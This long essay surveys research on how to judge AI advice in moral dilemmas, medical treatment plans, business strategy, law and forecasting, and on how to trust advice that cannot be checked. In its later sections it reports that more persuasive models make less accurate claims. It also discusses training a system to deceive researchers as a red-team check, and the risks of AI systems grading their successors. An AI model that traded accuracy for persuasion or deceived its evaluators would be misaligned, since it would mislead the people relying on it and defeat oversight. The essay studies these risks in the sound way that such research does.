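Functionalists could even accept Smith's requirement that a judge must care, but define caring by what it does. Presumably it leads a surgeon to check the file, ask another question and admit when she doesn't know. If a machine did these things because of internal states that played the same role as her concern, a functionalist would say it cared. Someone who thinks caring also requires feeling, or a life that can go well or badly, would disagree, and testing the machine's advice would not show which of them was right.

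### Quality and responsibility

Suppose a surgeon and a program would give a patient identical answers to every possible question, including follow-ups, and would express the same doubts. The claims that machines misread situations, confuse causes with correlations or can't tell when they are unsure wouldn't apply to this program, because each implies that the program's answers would differ from the surgeon's. The program would still have nothing at stake and couldn't be blamed, but this wouldn't make its advice any worse, since by assumption the advice is the same.

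The difference would matter for responsibility. If a surgeon's advice was careless and the operation goes wrong, the patient can demand an explanation, and the surgeon may feel remorse, pay damages or lose her licence. A program can generate an apology, but it suffers none of these consequences. Somebody else must answer for its advice, such as the hospital that installed it, the company that trained it or the doctor who passed the advice on.

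Smith concludes that we should use reckoning systems only when we are prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data they use. Nobody can inspect each inference in a model with billions of parameters, so taken literally this would rule out almost all advice from language models. A weaker rule would require only that a particular person or organisation answer for the results.

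Having something at stake could also affect the quality of real advice. Fear of blame may make a surgeon more careful, or it may make her recommend whatever is easiest to defend in court. We would have to measure which effect is larger.

Other objections concern the quality of the verdicts themselves. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". No moral theory makes the label relevant. A patient whose chatbot changed its recommendation because the options were relabelled should distrust the advice, whatever the patient thinks about machine minds.

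### The facsimile problem

A model may pass ordinary tests and still depend on such irrelevant features. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate. The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, and its answers may look the same either way.

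*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language (competence) from their use of it on particular occasions (performance). We often explain people's good performance by their competence. If a friend has given sensible advice about many different problems, we assume she understands such problems. The same inference is weaker for a language model, because it may have memorised published answers to the same problems.

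Competence in this sense affects the quality of advice because it helps predict what a model will do in untested cases. Haas and her co-authors argue that evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale, according to *UAB Reporter* (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, teaches. May objects to inferring that models have moral expertise from the fact that people like their advice, sometimes more than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. *Scientific American* reported that Christian Terwiesch, who worked on a study comparing the two sources of advice, also said that the appeal of a model's advice is hard to separate from the way the model delivers it.

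Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, designed to make a model fail if it only imitates reasoning. Some would use new cases that resemble familiar ones but call for a different answer. In one example, artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother, as would happen if his own father donated the sperm. A model that matched the wording to discussions of incest might condemn this for a reason that doesn't apply.

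Other tests would ask the same question in several formats. In earlier work, models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions when they had to write a brief reply instead of choosing from a list. These tests would resemble the medical exam tests in which researchers altered familiar questions, but their purpose is to find out what a moral verdict depends on.

Testers would also change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added and keep it when only the day changes. Testers need both kinds of change, because a model that condemned every lie would pass every test that changed only the day.

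To test advice about the operation, a tester could raise the patient's rating of life with the pain from 70 to 85, which should reverse the recommendation when the chance of recovery is 80%. Changing the patient's name should make no difference. But the test has no agreed answer if the tester adds that the patient's children would have to provide care after a paralysis, because people disagree about how far the children's interests should count. Haas and colleagues recognise the related problem that moral norms vary between cultures, and suggest that developing suitable tests for each culture may take a global effort.

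*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* describes another approach, which is to classify a model's argument by type and then ask the standard critical questions for that type. If the model had appealed to an expert's opinion, for example, a tester could ask whether the expert works in the relevant field. The idea is that a model that is merely imitating judgement should be unable to defend the individual steps of its argument. But the training corpus also contains many examples of people defending arguments, so a model could imitate the defence as well. People who judge well without being able to give reasons, such as the nurses who recognised infections in newborns, would also do badly on a test like this.

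Even a model that passed every test might lack competence in a stronger sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, present language models don't have it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem as a lack of stable commitments behind the words. Testers can at least look for such commitments by checking whether a model's verdicts are consistent with one another. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

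### Picking out what matters

Noticing what matters is an important part of moral competence, but most existing tests don't measure it. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None of the 69 checked whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict.

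In almost all the papers, as with Delphi, someone had already selected the morally relevant facts for the model. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They also doubt that hard moral questions have a single right answer to score against. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning it avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

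In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the relevant facts for themselves. They asked six models and a group of people without philosophical training to respond to 12 moral stories from earlier research. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses without being told which came from a model.

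In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories based on unpublished accounts. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added responses from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters.

The researchers analysed the comparisons with the same formula that turns human choices into reward-model scores, so we can convert their results into probabilities. The table shows how often we would expect raters to prefer a model's list of relevant features to the untrained people's list. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

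| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the untrained people on any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three of the six models were worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those three were also worse at weighting them. The models and people did not differ significantly in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy stories make models look more competent than they are.

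That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in several ways. The new stories were noisier, and the models could not have seen them in training, so either change could explain the drop. Different people also wrote the human responses in each experiment, and the researchers selected the best human response to each story but used each model's first attempt. If the second group wrote better responses, every model would look worse. GPT-4o had also helped rewrite the new stories, which may have given it an advantage.

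The raters were ordinary members of the public, and style may have influenced them. They rated the philosophers no higher than the untrained people on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise when it did. All six models are also old now.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, a follow-up from July 2026, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It tested eight models on original and altered versions of 1,000 stories covering many social settings and moral concerns. The alterations significantly changed how many features the models listed, but the overall assessment was still favourable. The larger and more varied set of stories is a clear improvement on the earlier 12. However, the method avoids the need for comparison with human experts by mainly checking whether a model's answers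 stay the same when they should, so it may not detect something a model overlooks every time.

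## How good is AI advice when something important is at stake?

Researchers have compared AI advice in medicine, business strategy and law with the opinions of specialists, who can notice omissions that a consistency test would miss. In forecasting, researchers can compare AI predictions with what later happened. These standards can give different results, because a plan that specialists approve of may still not help the patient, and a correct forecast doesn't show what anyone should have done.

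### Treatment plans

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems' advice on 100 cases based on real messages in which Stanford physicians had asked specialists for help. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated how far each action's benefits outweighed its harms, and an automated grader compared each AI system's plan with those ratings.

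The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four medical tools that look up sources before answering. A doctor who followed a system's plan exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system left out something the patient needed. The medical tools made the fewest.

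Wu and colleagues also had 101 US physicians write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with a chatbot running GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who consulted AI averaged fewer than two exchanges per case, and physicians left out many of the chatbot's good suggestions. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the chatbot's.

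The scoring rewards thoroughness. It combines precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 12 actions are appropriate. A physician names five of them and nothing else, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.42 and a score of 0.59. A model names 11 of them along with three inappropriate ones, and scores 0.85. The real scoring gave more weight to errors that could do more harm, so three dangerous mistakes would have lowered the model's score further. But a patient given 14 things to do may do only three, and the score doesn't measure whether the plan would lead the patient to choose the right three.

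Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians may not have considered part of the job. The grader also tended to count a step as missing when the plan only implied it. Both could make plans look more dangerous than they were.

Wu and colleagues kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved the recommendations. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it excludes decisions on which good doctors disagree. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) notes that two physicians with the same patient and information may choose differently. A decision that depends on the patient's own priorities, such as the operation for back pain, would probably have been left out of the test.

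An earlier comparison found a very large gap between a model and physicians. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview five written cases about how to manage a patient's care. Two doctors marked the answers using a scoring scheme that experts had drawn up for an earlier trial, which also provided the physicians' scores. The researchers did the same with six diagnostic cases. The table gives median scores.

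| Who answered | Management cases | Diagnostic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual resources | 34% | 74% |
| Physicians who could also use GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| o1-preview alone | 86% | 97% |

The figures are imprecise because there were so few cases. The model still clearly outperformed unaided physicians in management, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 66 points for its lead, but its lead in diagnosis could be due to chance.

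The diagnostic column also shows that physicians who could consult GPT-4 benefited little from its skill. They might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. GPT-4 helped more with patient management. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, it raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

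Physicians can also accept advice they should reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help. The invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they sometimes relied on the wrong answers. So a doctor who checks a chatbot's advice may reject some good recommendations and accept some bad ones.

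These studies provide good evidence that recent models can write plans that specialists rate above those of general physicians, at least for written cases with an agreed answer. None of the studies followed patients who had received the advice, so they don't show how many patients would have done better with it.

### Judging early and judging by degrees

Patients often need advice before all the facts are known. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reported that 21 models in a 2026 study were good at naming the final diagnosis from complete data but struggled at the start of a case, when they had little information.

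Physicians struggle at that stage too. Brodeur and colleagues gave the model o1 the records of 79 emergency-room cases at three stages of care. On arrival, o1 named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two senior physicians. By admission, o1 had reached 79.7%, and the physicians 75.9% and 68.4%. The model was least accurate on arrival, but its lead over the better physician was largest then. Diagnosis belongs to the predictive part of advice, however, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about which patients to treat first and where to send them.

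Script concordance tests measure how a new fact changes someone's judgement. Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and then learns that the patient has just got off a long flight. The test-taker rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Other questions ask how a new fact affects the case for a test or treatment.

The usual scoring rule gives partial credit according to how many doctors on an expert panel chose the same answer. If five doctors out of ten choose +1, four choose 0 and one chooses +2, then +1 earns full credit, 0 earns 4/5 and +2 earns 1/5. Someone who answers +2 is right that a clot is more likely but loses most of the credit for overstating how much more likely.

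*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a set of 750 such questions, with comparison scores from 1,070 medical students, 193 doctors in training and 300 senior physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results that McCoy and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but scored below senior trainees and senior physicians.

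*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. That is, they treated irrelevant facts as relevant and weak evidence as strong. This is a serious fault in an adviser, since a patient who mentions one more symptom could get a completely different recommendation. But some of the lost marks may reflect how the models used the scale, as happened when general models rated research pitches.

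PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible when the evidence is uncertain. The results on this are mixed, since GPT-4o beat o1-preview, which was trained this way, but o3, which was also trained this way, beat both. All of these models are at least a year old. The test compares their answers with an expert panel's opinions, so it can't show when a model is right and the panel is wrong.

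Triage involves weighing the risk of recommending too little care against the risk of recommending too much. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), physicians and models decided whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a doctor in person, or needed other medical resources. Most models were about as accurate as the physicians on the basic cases, but most also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

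This could be a mistake about the facts or a different view of the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has something serious, and suppose that missing it would be *k* times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Sending the patient to a doctor is better when *pk* > 1 − *p*, which means

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

The patient should go when the risk is above 10% if *k* is 9, or above 5% if *k* is 19. A physician using the first threshold and a model using the second would disagree even if both put the risk at 7%. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for the probability as well as the recommendation. If the probabilities match, the disagreement is about how bad an unnecessary visit is, and more medical data won't settle it.

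### Ranking business plans

Business strategy has no equivalent of a medical specialist's agreed treatment plan, so researchers have mostly asked whether models agree with investors and other experts. Using material from a start-up accelerator and a business competition, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies at a level comparable to entrepreneurs and investors. Doshi and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts rank two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and the other submitted to a competition. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble the experts'.

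Combining ratings helps because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose each rating is the sum of a business's quality, with a variance of 1, and random noise, with a variance of 3. One rating then has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5 with quality. The average of 12 independent ratings has a noise variance of 3/12 = 0.25, so its correlation with quality is 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that appears in every rating. If the model rates some businesses higher for reasons unrelated to their quality, and this bias has a variance of 1, the correlation between the average rating and quality can't exceed 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, however many ratings we use.

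Researchers writing in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026 described a preference of this kind, which they called "trendslop". Language models they asked for strategic advice tended to recommend whatever was fashionable in management, with little regard for the company's circumstances. Repeating the question wouldn't help, because the models would favour the same fashionable ideas each time.

This is compatible with the studies by Csaszar and Doshi. Ranking detailed business plans gives a model many specifics to compare, while a broad question about strategy makes it easier to give a stock answer. Investors may like fashionable ideas too, in which case some of the agreement between models and experts comes from shared taste, much as a model can predict journal tiers by learning what editors favour.

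Agreement rates can also fail to show that a model's advice ignores context. If standing out from competitors is the right strategy for 60% of companies and competing on price is right for the rest, a model that always recommends standing out will be right 60% of the time without using any facts about the company. A better test would present the model with two companies that need opposite strategies and count its advice as correct only if it gets both right.

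Neither Csaszar's nor Doshi's main comparison was based on how the businesses later performed. Investors back many companies that fail, so a model could match investors' judgements perfectly and still give advice that loses money.

### Strategies that go against the data

An obviously good strategy soon attracts imitators, so some of the most valuable strategies look doubtful at first. Several researchers think models trained on existing data are badly suited to finding them.

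In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue that AI systems predict from data, whereas people can start with a causal theory of how something could work, even one that conflicts with most of the available evidence. They call this mismatch a data–belief asymmetry and think it is often useful because people can use the theory to decide which experiments to run and what new data to look for.

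Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By around 1900, most attempts at powered flight had failed, and a system that extrapolated from that record would have predicted more failures. The Wright brothers instead treated lift, power and control as separate problems. They believed powered flight was possible before they had the data to support that belief, and they produced the data by acting on it, building a wind tunnel to take their own measurements when the published figures on wings proved unreliable.

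Felin and Holweg argue against a view they attribute to Daniel Kahneman, among others. Kahneman said in 2018 that "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible" and saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do with enough data.

*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) makes a more technical argument for a similar conclusion. Language models learn common patterns faster than rare ones and give common continuations more probability. The method for choosing the next token can then remove rare continuations altogether. One popular method keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. McBride concludes that models are very good at expressing the average of what people have written about a subject. He considers them useful for most strategic tasks but thinks their architecture currently prevents them from making real breakthroughs.

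The best reply is that a rare conclusion can follow from a series of likely steps. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can solve a sum it has never seen. The probabilities also depend on the prompt. Competing on price may be the most common advice in general, but very unlikely advice when the prompt describes a company with the highest costs in its industry.

Later training can also move a model away from what is common. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, which is how AlphaZero learned chess without human games to imitate. GPT-6 Astra also tested its own guesses about the rules of unfamiliar games, which is close to what Felin and Holweg mean by using a theory to generate data. So the claim that such systems can only extrapolate from existing text is too strong.

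Still, those games gave immediate feedback on every move, while a company may wait years to learn whether a strategy works and can seldom make many attempts. Nobody has shown that AI systems can pick out good strategies that most people reject.

It is also unclear how well people do this, because we remember the Wright brothers and forget most of the equally confident inventors whose theories were wrong. Suppose one unpopular strategy in 100 succeeds and returns 200 times the investment, while the others lose everything. An adviser who rejects all 100 is right 99% of the time, yet investing equally in all of them would double the money. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an adviser's value here. The useful skill is telling which unpopular strategies have a better than one in 100 chance of success. Researchers could measure this skill by having models and investors choose among rejected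 proposals, then waiting to see which ones work.

### Judges and ordinary people

In law, it isn't obvious that a model should agree with the experts. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o an experiment in which other researchers had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in a fictional war-crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on similar questions.

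Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, while professional judges had responded strongly to sympathy but not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions but could not get it to decide more like the judges.

GPT-4o failed if the standard is agreement with experienced judges. Someone who thinks courts should treat sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants alike could instead fault the judges. Others think that experienced judges notice when a rule would produce an injustice, and that their sympathy is part of good judgement. The experiment shows that the model and the judges gave weight to different things, but deciding which judged better requires a view about what a judge's job is.

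Agreement is a more natural standard when the law asks what an ordinary person would think. Courts often decide whether someone behaved as a reasonable person would, but they rarely have survey evidence. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether language models could supply that evidence. It repeated three published human-subject experiments using language models, which produced nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

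A model might give the expected answer because the law was in its training data, or because the question reveals what the researcher hopes to find. Arbel used scenarios that were unlikely to be in the training data and put each decision in a separate session, with a randomly assigned version of the scenario. The model therefore couldn't compare versions and adjust one answer to fit another.

The models reproduced several human patterns that differ from what textbooks teach. One concerns negligence. In a well-known test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

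*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. If a $100 railing would prevent a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury, then *PL* is $200 and the owner should have installed it. But the people in the original experiment cared more about whether others usually take the precaution than about this calculation, and so did the models. The models also matched people in regarding hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair.

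Arbel found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. This resembles the script concordance results, where models often overstated how far a new fact should change a diagnosis. Such a model could help a court that only wants to know whether people care about a hidden fee, but a court setting compensation also needs to know how much they care.

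The 10,000 decisions are also less informative than they sound. Running a model many times gives a precise estimate of how that model responds, just as questioning one forgetful person 10,000 times would for that person's views. It doesn't make the model's answers closer to the public's. The evidence on how close they are comes from the three comparisons with real people.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) oppose using language models to interpret contracts and statutes, which Arbel and others had proposed. Kevin Newsom, a US judge, had already asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" for an opinion in an insurance case. Grimmelman and colleagues say that such methods have to close two gaps, one of which is a reliability gap, because small changes to the prompt can reverse the answer. When they re-examined their opponents' examples, they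 found the results brittle and often arbitrary.

The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly stable answer may measure the wrong thing. A huge survey of cereal eaters could establish very precisely what they believe the sun's temperature is, but it would be a bad way to find out the temperature. Similarly, the probability a model gives a phrase may not match how the people who signed a contract understood the phrase.

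Arbel's experiments partly close both gaps, because he repeated each question many times and compared the answers with data from people. But a court would mainly want to use a model on a question that nobody has surveyed, so it couldn't make that comparison. Three successful comparisons give some reason to trust the model on a fourth question about negligence or contracts, but much less reason to trust it on a subject where people's reactions may follow a different pattern.

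### Forecasting what will happen

Forecasting questions have answers that don't depend on experts' opinions. In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament in which people and programs predict the same events. In the summer of 2025, the best AI entry had come eighth. AI can therefore compete with very good human forecasters on these questions.

A single win is still limited evidence, because luck has a large effect on forecasting scores. A common measure is the Brier score,

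(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose 80% of a certain kind of event happen. A forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.16, and one who always says 70% will average 0.17. Over 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster would still get the better score about 19% of the time. In a tournament with many strong entrants, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky.

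One striking forecast is even weaker evidence. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?*, military strategy scholar Kenneth Payne describes asking a language model whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended in summer 2021, months before the invasion. In nine of ten runs, it rated an invasion "likely", which on his scale means a probability of roughly 60% to 79%. But all ten answers concern a single event, so they show consistency rather than accuracy. A model that predicted invasions everywhere would have done just as well. Payne also already knew the outcome when he chose the question.

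Forecasting well is only part of an adviser's job. Suppose a system correctly estimates a 70% chance of an invasion. A government still has to decide whether to close its embassy, and that depends on how it weighs the safety of its staff against its ability to help its citizens there.

Tournament questions are also usually about what will happen, while advice depends on what would happen under each option. Someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know how the next five years would go after leaving and after staying. Only one of those forecasts can ever be checked. A system could learn to predict the choices people make and what usually follows them without learning what those choices cause. For example, people who leave their jobs may do better afterwards because those with good offers are the ones who leave.

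Brodeur and colleagues' results in medicine suggest that an AI adviser can improve a great deal at what experts look for in a plan without getting much better at estimating probabilities. On the management cases, o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4. But on five cases that asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, it performed about as well as GPT-4, except on a heart stress test, where it did better.

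### Why convincing advice may not be good advice

A patient or a company director usually can't look up a forecasting record for the question at hand, and may judge the advice by how convincing it is, which has become a poor guide to its quality. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

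The donations are a real outcome, but they measure persuasion. They don't show that the cause deserved the money or that the donors could afford it. Debaters learn to argue for whichever side they are given, so a good debater can make a strong case for the wrong side. A system that debates better than they do may be able to do the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured accuracy in an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025. They tested 19 language models on hundreds of political issues and checked the models' factual claims. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, which people can hardly check during a conversation. The results concern politics, so this trade-off may be smaller in medicine or business.

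The same problem arises in law. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude entire case files and asked it to write judicial decisions. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that people who trust such texts take their persuasiveness as proof of a principled process, even though the experiments show that a model can write persuasive legal prose without one. In medicine, Wu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one. Most of the severe errors they found were omissions, which a patient can't detect by reading the advice closely.

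A convincing argument should count for less the more often the adviser would be equally convincing when wrong. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that an operation is the right choice. A brilliant adviser argues convincingly for the operation 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. After hearing the argument, the patient should still put the chance at 50%. A clumsier adviser is convincing 60% of the time when the operation is right and only 20% of the time when it is wrong. If this adviser convinces the patient, the chance rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

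## What could justify relying on advice that cannot be checked in time?

A convincing argument may be wrong, so a record of good advice would be a better reason to rely on an adviser. Such a record is hard to build when decisions are rare. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman put the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of starting each year, preventing it is worth up to $100 billion a year. But even if a government spends nothing, there is a 74% chance that 30 years will pass without one. An adviser who rightly recommended the spending would probably look wrong for decades.

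Without results to show whether its advice was right, a system can't learn to reduce its errors, and an examiner can't tell whether it is skilled or lucky. Human experts have the same difficulty because, as Kahneman and Klein argued, reliable intuition requires practice with quick, clear feedback.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose a government's current adviser is right 60% of the time, and a new one may be right 70% of the time. The number of independent decisions needed to detect the difference is roughly

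*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 180.

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Few governments will ever face 180 decisions of the same kind. At one decision a year, the test would outlast many generations of AI systems. The figure of 180 also depends on knowing the current adviser's success rate exactly. If we had to test both advisers on separate decisions, we would need about 360 for each.

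A short record can mislead. Over ten decisions, an adviser who is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven right. A large difference between advisers takes far fewer decisions to detect than a small one, and fewer than 20 are enough to distinguish an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. These figures apply only if somebody can eventually tell which decisions were right, which may be impossible for a choice such as leaving a job.

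### Choosing methods that work on other questions

Shulman proposes testing which ways of reasoning work on questions with known answers, then using them on questions without known answers. Researchers would write rules of good reasoning in plain language. These might require a system to state its hypothesis before seeing the data, or to check whether it would reach the same conclusion if the two political parties in a dispute swapped places. The researchers would then measure how each set of rules affected the system's accuracy.

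Changing a procedure can measurably improve the reliability of its results. Shulman says that only about half the studies in leading scientific journals produce the same result when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are. These studies seem to replicate about as often as their statistics imply.

Shulman would keep the set of rules small, because a huge set could contain the answers its authors wanted. Researchers would also train a system to deceive them while obeying the rules, to see whether it could get a false conclusion past them. They could also try the rules on hard questions from the past, such as whether the data available in 1900 were enough to anticipate quantum mechanics. That test would be fair only for a system that had not been trained on text about quantum mechanics.

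In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version, which involves training several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions". One might give intuitions more weight than another, or favour simple theories more strongly. Whichever system did best in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting would then answer philosophical questions.

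The main objection is that reasoning that works well on checkable questions may not work well on uncheckable ones. A preference for simple theories has worked well in physics, but the correct moral theory may not be simple. Two systems could also make identical forecasts while giving different weight to moral intuitions, and we could not tell from any forecasting score which was right. The hospital's triage records had the same limitation, since they fitted both "treat the sickest first" and "treat the oldest first".

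The blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning well may not be enough without the right moral intuitions to start from. But he finds it hard to see what else could assure us if a system reasoned superbly wherever we could check it and still went wrong in philosophy. A reader replied on the website of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, that we could also ask whether the system's rules are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog suggested also testing the system on philosophical questions whose answers we are already confident about. Both checks are sensible, but they rely on the human judgement that the systems are supposed to improve on.

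Shulman's plan is more promising for disputes that mix facts with values. He points out that people who wanted to keep women out of certain professions sometimes argued that women didn't want to enter them, in which case the ban would have been pointless. Better reasoning can expose such claims and leave people with less to disagree about. For the operation, better reasoning could improve the estimate of an 80% chance of recovery, but it couldn't settle whether life with the pain rates a 70 or an 85 for the patient.

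### Systems that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder" of evaluators. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to train better systems. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would not mark a system down merely for disagreeing with them.

The ladder depends on the premise that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. This is often true of people, since many readers can tell that a philosopher is brilliant without being able to write anything as good. But another reader on Forethought's site questioned whether it is true in general, and there is some evidence that it is difficult to judge work by someone more capable than oneself.

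In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Each model used as a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones. A judge that is right 80% of the time would give a perfect model 80% and a copy of itself 100%.

A defender of the ladder can reply that its graders would assess arguments instead of comparing answers with their own. This avoids that problem, but the graders may then reward skilful writing instead of sound reasoning. When language models judged written solutions to maths problems, they tended to favour the stronger model's solution even when it was wrong.

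Errors could also build up. If each generation has a 5% chance of introducing a flaw that later graders share and so fail to notice, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. AlphaZero also learned partly from its own ratings, but the rules of chess determined the result of every game. The ladder has no such check once the human philosophers are no longer involved.

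Bentham's Bulldog also considers the possibility that skill never leads to a single answer, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people seem to know some substantive philosophical truths, such as that the external world is real, and that whatever made this possible may work for machines too. Developers could also build several ladders from different starting points and trust only the conclusions they share.

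### Agreement between systems

If advisers make independent errors, agreement between them is strong evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. With ties settled at random, their majority verdict is right 93.8% of the time. Once we have seen the votes, the margin matters. If the majority leads by *d* votes, the probability that it is right is

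1 / (1 + (0.3/0.7)ᵈ).

An 8–6 split has a margin of two, so the probability is only 84.5%. If all 14 agree, it exceeds 99.999%.

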